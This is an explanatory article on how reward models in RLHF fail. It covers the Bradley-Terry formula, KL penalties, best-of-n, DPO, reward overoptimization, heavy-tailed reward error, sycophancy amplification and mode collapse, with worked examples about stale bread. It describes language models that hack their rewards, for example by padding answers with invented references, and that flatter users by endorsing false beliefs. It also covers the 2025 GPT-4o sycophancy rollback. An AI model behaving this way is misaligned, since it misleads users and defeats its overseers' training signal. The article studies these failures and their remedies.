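# Reward-model failures in training on human and AI feedback: distributional drift, sycophancy and mode collapse

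## How a learned reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, using Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

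The second model, known as the reward model, only approximates human judgment, and people can misjudge whether an answer is true or useful. Training a language model hard to increase its reward score can therefore make it worse. The language model can shift toward kinds of answers that the reward model scores wrongly, agree with users who are mistaken, or give a narrower range of answers.

### From a prompt to a score

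A freshly pretrained language model has learned only to continue text, so it might follow the question "Why does bread go stale?" with five more questions about bread. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to many prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and its dataset for this stage held about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, the fixed starting point for the training that follows. A "policy" here is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

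Next, a rater compares two responses from the fine-tuned model to the bread question. Response A gives water escaping into the air as the cause. Response B explains that starch in the crumb recrystallizes as the loaf ages, which stiffens it even in a sealed bag. The rater picks B. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be incorrect. To save time, the InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

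The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, since the formula uses only score differences.

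Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the bread example, that loss is 0.20 if the rater chose B and 1.70 if the rater chose A, so choices that the formula made less probable have a larger effect on the parameters.

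The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that people violate this assumption when their preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or when different raters want different things. The approximation still generalizes to new raters of a similar kind. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups that supplied the training data.

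### Optimization and the KL penalty

The last stage changes the language model itself. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight β determines how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimization of the reward.

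This problem has an exact solution, which both Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

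Adding a response C to the bread example, with invented numbers, shows how sharp the update can be. The reference policy gives C only one time in twenty, but C scores 3.0.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drying out) | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| B (starch) | 2.0 | 45% | 65% | 14% |
| C (rare, high score) | 3.0 | 5% | 19% | 86% |

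With a weak push, B gains most. With a strong one, C takes over, and everything depends on whether C deserves its 3.0.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The penalty does not correct the reward itself, as a bug described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) illustrates. The bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, and the resulting model optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

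Developers approach the optimum in several ways. One is policy-gradient training, which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update changes the policy.

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model's parameters. This also moves the output distribution away from the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compute the size of this shift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

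Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of policy(y)/reference(y), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, raising that ratio for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy's probabilities still define a reward, and that reward can still be overoptimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents this in methods of this type.

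### What changes with an AI judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and many developers now get some or all of their comparisons from a language model. A prompted model receives the bread question and both responses, often with a list of written principles (as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI), and returns a choice or a score. The fitting and optimization steps can stay the same.

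In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) ask how well an AI's choices match people's when an AI gives the feedback, and how any bias in those choices affects later training. Lambert says that the amount of AI feedback used in the newest models is not public. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with an automatic check of the answer, but no such check exists for tone or general helpfulness.

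### Three failures

Distributional drift is the policy's movement toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose response C answers the bread question under six headings with a dozen invented journal references. The raters liked the occasional real reference, so the reward model gives response C a 3.0, though no rater judged anything like it. Overoptimization means optimizing the score past the point where true quality begins to fall.

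Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a user writes, "I keep my bread in the fridge so it won't go stale. Smart, right?" The accurate reply is no, because cold makes bread go stale faster by speeding up the recrystallization of starch, but a sycophantic model praises the habit.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which repeated samples for one prompt say nearly the same thing. For example, a model asked twenty times for the first line of a story about a baker might write nineteen lines in which a woman named Elara wakes before dawn to the smell of yeast. Each line may be good on its own. The loss shows only across samples, so a rater who sees one pair at a time can easily miss it.

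### Why a fixed reward model is exposed to all three

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The reward model is a measure, and optimization turns it into a target. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what people wanted.

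Drift occurs because the reward model learns from comparisons of responses that predate the policy it later scores. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from the supervised policies, before optimization against the reward model began. As optimization changes the policy's responses, the reward model has to extrapolate. Its errors do not average out, because optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up volleys that repeated endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar with text, where under strong enough optimization the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with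 human preference.

New comparisons help less against sycophancy, because the comparisons themselves may be at fault. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a reward model learns from approval, which can differ from quality. If a user mentions keeping bread in the fridge, a rater who does the same may well choose the response that congratulates the user. The reward model then learns that preference, and a small β amplifies it. Reward models can also add their own bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

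Mode collapse can happen even when the reward model makes no errors. The reward model scores each response separately, so it does not reward variety. Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, small differences in reward still have a large effect. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 between two responses that were equally likely before training makes one more than seven times as likely as the other. If that difference is only noise in the reward model, the policy becomes much less likely to give an equally good answer.

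### What each kind of evidence can establish

We can prove mathematically that a failure follows from stated assumptions. The formula for the optimal policy, for instance, holds for any reward. But a real training run stops short of the optimum, and we cannot prove how far short, or whether real raters and reward models meet the assumptions.

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimized against the proxies. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward stands in for true quality. Researchers can compute the gold reward at every step, whereas collecting human ratings that often is rarely affordable. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too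 complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the size gap mimics this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias still use this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Such experiments cleanly isolate the reward model as a cause, but they treat the gold model's own biases as truth, so a gold model that favors flattery makes flattering answers look better than they are.

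Studies of preference data and human raters examine that weakness directly. They can show that people choose agreeable answers over accurate ones, and that reward models learn the same preference. Testing whether training then amplifies it requires training a policy. Comparing checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) can identify the stage at which a behavior appears or variety disappears. But each stage combines data, algorithm and settings, so a change during preference training is not enough to show that the reward model caused it. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that pretrained models already show sycophancy, and that it was unclear how much RLHF adds.

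Using AI judges in experiments lets researchers change the judge or its instructions while keeping everything else the same. But the results may not carry over to another judge, let alone to people.

Deployed assistants provide the only direct evidence of what reaches users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert, summarizing OpenAI's account, points to a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Outsiders cannot retrain the model without that signal to see whether the flattery goes away, so they depend on OpenAI's account of the cause.

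A test of a remedy can show only that a bias fell on the prompts it used. A reward model that no longer favors responses that say "you're right" may still favor a softer form of agreement that the test didn't include.

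## Mathematical analysis of reward error and sycophancy

A reward model's score is the true reward plus some error. Whether optimizing the score does harm depends on how large the error can get and whether the error is related to the quality of the response.

### Independent noise

The simplest assumption is that the error is pure noise. Write V for the true reward of a response, X for the error, and U = V + X for the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues work out what a proxy score then tells us about true reward. If V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions,

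E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left-hand side is the average true reward among responses whose proxy score is u. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose V and X each have mean zero and variance 1. Then the share is one half, so responses that score 4 have an average true reward of 2. If the variance of the noise rises to 3, their average true reward is only 1.

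High-scoring responses are therefore worse than their proxy scores indicate, but still better than low-scoring ones. The fraction is never negative, so expected true reward rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall "regressional Goodhart". The formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

The conclusion also holds for training, even though training doesn't select responses with one exact score. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels when we normalize the weights. The responses are exactly as good, on average, as if the developer had optimized the true reward at the same β, and lowering β can only improve them. In the example with variances of 1, setting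 β = 0.5 raises the proxy reward by 4 and the true reward by 2. However, the noise makes the policy move twice as far from the reference for the same gain in true reward (a KL divergence of 4 instead of 2).

Best-of-n selects directly on the score, so it needs a further condition on the shape of the distributions. Efron's 1965 theorem, reviewed in *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), covers distributions whose log density never curves upward, such as the normal and the exponential. If V and X are independent and both have this shape, the expected value of V never falls as V + X rises. Noise without this shape can break the rule. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and a bug adds 10 points to a random 1% of responses. Best-of-20 gives an average true reward of about 1.5, but best-of-100 gives only about 1.1, because the winning response out of 100 is usually one that received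 the extra points.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell, so at least one assumption must have failed. They attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. The error then grows with the length of the response, so it isn't noise, and it grows just where extra length has stopped helping.

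The KL-optimal policy can therefore produce a decline only if the error depends on quality, as with length, or has such extreme values that the average of exp(X/β) is infinite and the cancellation fails.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are an example. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer defines a policy.

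*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward ends up no higher than the reference's. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, an error above 1,000 occurs in one of every billion responses on average. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference has an average proxy reward at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15.

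Larger, rarer errors can produce the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. A policy whose responses have errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the tail were exponential (e^−t), either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10. The KL penalty protects against rare high scores only if their probability falls fast enough as scores increase.

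Many other policies also score well, and which one emerges depends on the course of training, so Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find these ones. They worry more about setups that cap the KL divergence or adjust β to keep it near a target, as developers commonly do. With the KL divergence limited in this way, once the proxy reward is large, the policy gains more by giving up quality for bigger errors than by making the errors less often.

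One crude form of optimization keeps only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than the true reward, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to that of the reference policy. Very high scores almost always come from an enormous error, which is unrelated to the response's quality. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore eliminate the gains from optimization, but in this limit it doesn't make responses worse on average than the reference policy's.

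A reward model with limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, what matters is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify, though random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output.

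They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama's usual output. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out better ones.

If tails are light, heavy-tailed error probably doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the error in those experiments depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Such dependence can make a reward model a poor target for optimization even when its error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the true reward V is normal with variance 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 get normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4, and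 all others get an exact score. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and as the cutoff for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected responses falls back to zero.

If heavy tails occur, a different penalty can handle them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The proof covers tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1, but not power laws like the 1/t³ above.

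To test the idea, the experimenters had to make the tails heavy by raising a small reward model's scores to powers as high as 10, which preserved their order. With the KL penalty, the relation between proxy and gold reward became erratic, and stronger Rényi penalties made it smoother. This supports the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training needs these penalties, because the heavy tails were artificial.

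### Why low average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Like the training data, those comparisons predate optimization. As Liu and colleagues put it, the error that matters is the error on the responses that optimization selects, and the average error over recorded comparisons can be a poor guide to it.

An invented example shows how badly a policy can do even when the reward model's average error is small. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers to the bread question is padded with made-up references. The true reward for these answers is −5, but the reward model gives them 10. It correctly gives every other answer 0. The average error is only 0.0015 points, and a test set of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of containing no padded answer. Yet at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the relative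 probability of padded answers by e^10, or about 22,000, and gives them 69% of the time. The proxy reward rises to 6.9 and the true reward falls to −3.4.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any fixed level of average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to a bad policy, and penalties like the KL term don't remove the problem. They also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data. In the bread example, the error would have to be small even compared with the one-in-10,000 chance of a padded answer.

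*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that separates the reward model's error on its training distribution from a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution and amplifies the error. We can see this in the bread example by applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with the reference policy's answers as the training distribution. The root-mean-square error is 0.15, and the amplification (the square root of the average squared probability ratio) is about 69. Their product, 10.3, is almost exactly the gap between the policy's proxy reward and its true reward. If the policy gives responses that could never have appeared in the training data, the ratio is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

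Best-of-n has the same weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that with large n it can overfit to reward errors on responses that are rare under the reference policy. The chance that a padded answer to the bread question is sampled and selected rises from 0.2% with 16 samples to 63% with 10,000.

All of these results allow for a bad policy, but we can't use them to predict what it will do. We can be more specific about sycophancy because we know which feature of the response to track.

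### How reward tilt becomes sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let A equal 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over such prompts. (The paper writes β for the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of β here. The formulas below follow the convention used so far.)

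Their first theorem gives the change in agreement on a single prompt when a developer moves from the reference policy to the optimal policy:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

Both the covariance and the average are over responses from the reference policy. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(r/β), so its rate of agreement is E[A × e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting the original rate, E[A], gives Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than the others.

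Suppose the reference policy endorses keeping bread in the fridge 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every endorsement 1 point more than every correction. This difference is the reward tilt. At β = 1, an endorsement gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a correction, so the endorsement rate rises to 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%. At β = 0.5, the relative weight is e² ≈ 7.39, and the endorsement rate is about 65%.

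| β | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 53% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change also depends on how undecided the reference policy is. If it almost never endorses the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify. But in the right-hand column, a reference policy that is right 98% of the time stays mostly right under moderate optimization, then endorses the false belief more often than not at β = 0.25.

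Real scores vary within each group, but when optimization is weak (β is large), only each group's mean score affects the result. The change in agreement is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the amount by which the mean score of agreeing responses exceeds that of correcting ones, where p is the original rate of agreement. If agreeing responses have the higher mean score (the mean-gap condition), a small amount of optimization increases sycophancy.

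When optimization is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, every agreeing response scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for a small fraction with a high score. If that fraction is 1% and the high score is 5, agreement has the higher mean, and its share of responses rises from 20% to 22% at β = 1. At β = 0.5, its share falls below 1% because the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. Conversely, a reward model that prefers corrections on average could still produce a sycophantic policy if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

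Best-of-n follows a similar rule:

change in agreement = n × Cov(A, q^(n−1))

Here q is a response's rank, measured as the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tilt of 0.01 can do as much harm as a tilt of 10. If every endorsement outranks every correction, best-of-n endorses the false belief whenever at least one of the n samples does. If 20% of the reference policy's responses endorse the belief, best-of-n endorses it 59% of the time with 4 samples and 97% of the time with 16. Unlike the earlier formula, this formula is exact for actual sampling.

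### From rater bias to reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt toward agreement to comparisons between one agreeing response and one correcting response, which they call mixed pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. They measure rater bias as the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals this bias exactly.

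A tilt of 1 point therefore corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 73% of the time. Even if they choose it only 55% of the time, which is a tilt of 0.2 points, training at β = 0.1 still raises the policy's agreement rate from 20% to 65%.

The bias is toward whatever the user believes rather than toward one side of an issue. Raters might prefer responses that agree with the user, both when the user thinks the fridge keeps bread fresh and when the user thinks it ruins bread overnight. Balancing the dataset between the two opinions would therefore not remove the bias.

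The difference in mean reward between agreement and correction depends on average log-odds, so the win rate alone doesn't determine which scores higher. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the pairs of an agreeing response and a correction, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections the higher mean score.

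Real preferences won't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias toward agreement still guarantees a positive mean gap if the bias is large compared with the misfit. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. When the bias is too small relative to the misfit, the gap can be negative. In the paper's example with four responses, the bias is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a mean gap of −0.07.

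The paper offers two explanations for why raters would prefer agreement. A rater may like the more supportive answer even when they know it is wrong, or may share the user's mistake. The second explanation implies that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is sure to hold the belief in question. The paper presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

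### A penalty on agreement

The same mathematics suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible (in KL divergence) to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one. The developer can get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, where

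λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀))

and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses from the reference policy. In the fridge example, λ is 1 at every β. It cancels the tilt, and agreement stays at 20%. When scores vary, the right penalty depends on β, so a developer who changes the strength of optimization has to recompute it. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each group untouched, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one.

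However, the guarantee is only that training won't add sycophancy, and the 20% that was already there remains. Computing a separate λ for every prompt also takes too much computation to be practical, so the paper offers a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The paper doesn't test either version by training a model. It cites Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal read from a model's internal activations, as evidence that penalties of this kind can work.

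### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the earlier steps of the argument. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts by Sharma and colleagues, in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the assistant's answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a language model to support the user's view, and 64 correcting ones by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

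Agreement had a higher mean score than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so correction scored higher on most prompts. The proportion favoring agreement was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant. Whether optimization makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the size of the tilts in each direction and on how evenly the reference policy splits between agreement and correction on those prompts, which a count of positive tilts doesn't measure.

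The second test examined whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. The prompts were divided by the sign of the tilt, and best-of-n was run with a different language model. As n increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. Part of this result is close to guaranteed, since the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and select the responses. But the result also shows that a tilt measured on responses written under instructions held for responses that another model gave without such instructions.

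A version of that model trained with PPO was more sycophantic. This fits the theory but, like other comparisons of checkpoints, doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone, confidence or length as well as in agreement. The paper acknowledges this weakness and doesn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured tilt could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy. One of the three used to illustrate the score distributions asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, which contains no factual error to correct.

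### How far the assumptions hold

The covariance formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum separately on every prompt. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one affects the others, and the theory does not model this effect. If agreement earns a higher reward on a third of prompts, the policy might learn to agree more in general, including on prompts where a correction would earn more. It might instead learn to correct more in general, including on prompts where agreement would earn more.

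The link from rater bias to tilt assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. With limited data, a reward model can favor agreement for reasons unrelated to what raters wanted, for instance because agreeable answers in the training data happened to be better written. A measured tilt therefore doesn't prove that the raters were biased, but it still predicts what optimization will do, because the covariance formula holds for any reward. Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI oversight, but by the same formula, an AI judge that favors agreement would cause the same problem.

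The penalty has the most demanding requirements. It needs a detector for responses that endorse the user's belief, and endorsement often depends on framing. For example, "Lots of people keep bread in the fridge, and it does slow down mold" is true and suggests that the user is right without quite saying so. If the detector misses such answers, the policy can keep the reward for agreeing without incurring the penalty. According to the paper, optimizing against the detector risks exploiting its errors, which is the same problem that the reward model had. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the policy for agreeing with users who are right.

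## Mathematical analysis of lost diversity

A model can lose variety because its training went wrong, or because training succeeded at an objective whose best solution has little variety. We can tell these causes apart by working out what a perfectly trained policy would look like.

Without a KL penalty, a model that fully maximized reward would give only the highest-scoring response, or those tied for the top score. Korbak and colleagues note that better exploration during training wouldn't change this. They accept that in tasks like translation, a user may want only the best output. But a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and choosing an answer by comparing many samples often works better than taking the most probable one. Some users also want variety itself, such as someone asking for twenty opening lines for a story about a baker.

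Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty solves this problem by preserving the reference policy's fluency and diversity. How much diversity it preserves depends on how large the penalty coefficient is relative to the differences in reward between outputs.

### The ratio between two responses

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the optimal policy. Each probability is proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing one by the other cancels the normalizing constant, and taking logarithms gives

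log [policy(y₁) / policy(y₂)] = log [reference(y₁) / reference(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, only the reward gap matters, and a small β magnifies it. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. A slight preference among raters for familiar wording (typicality bias) could easily produce such a gap. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, doesn't help if the bonus has an equally small weight.

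Equal rewards are common when developers check answers automatically and give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. The reward term is then zero for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Optimization removes wrong answers but never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) describes a pattern consistent with this, in which training on automatic checks reliably raises the chance that a single sample is correct but often doesn't raise the chance that at least one of several samples is correct by a comparable amount. Equal rewards don't create an imbalance either, so if the reference policy divides its probability evenly among the correct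 answers, the optimal policy does too.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two responses are equally likely at exactly one value of β:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log reference(y₁) − log reference(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. One high-reward region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.132 as the point where the policy should switch from the first region to the second, and the trained policy did switch when β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

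For responses B and C to the bread question (scores of 2.0 and 3.0, reference probabilities of 45% and 5%), the crossover is at β ≈ 0.46, where the optimal policy gives each response 49% of the time. Their probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only if β is between about 0.35 and 0.67. Another prompt with different scores would need a different range, so a developer who uses one β for every prompt can't keep the responses balanced on all of them.

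### Changing the penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ reference). Swapping the arguments gives the forward KL divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), which becomes very large if the policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy gives often. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so switching to forward KL seems like an obvious way to prevent the loss of diversity.

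GX-Chen and colleagues explain that these labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If you fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL puts it on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible distribution can match both peaks under either divergence. Language models are flexible, so what matters is the distribution that the penalized objective favors. With a forward KL penalty, it is

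policy(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards still keep their original ratio. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the top response takes nearly everything. The bread example shows how the two penalties compare:

| β | Reverse KL: A, B, C | Forward KL: A, B, C |
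|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16%, 65%, 19% | 19%, 40%, 41% |
| 0.25 | under 0.1%, 14%, 86% | 5%, 11%, 84% |
| 0.01 | about 0%, about 0%, about 100% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 99.4% |

Under forward KL, the probability of the losing responses falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The reward gap that produced a ratio of 2.7 × 10^43 now produces a ratio of only about 200. But a user who samples a few responses would hardly notice the difference, and at β = 1 forward KL gives C more probability than reverse KL does.

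Training with a forward KL penalty also doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence toward any fixed target. Following that gradient toward the optimal policy would require fine-tuning on samples from that policy, which are generally too hard to obtain. Methods that fine-tune on responses filtered for high reward approximate this process.

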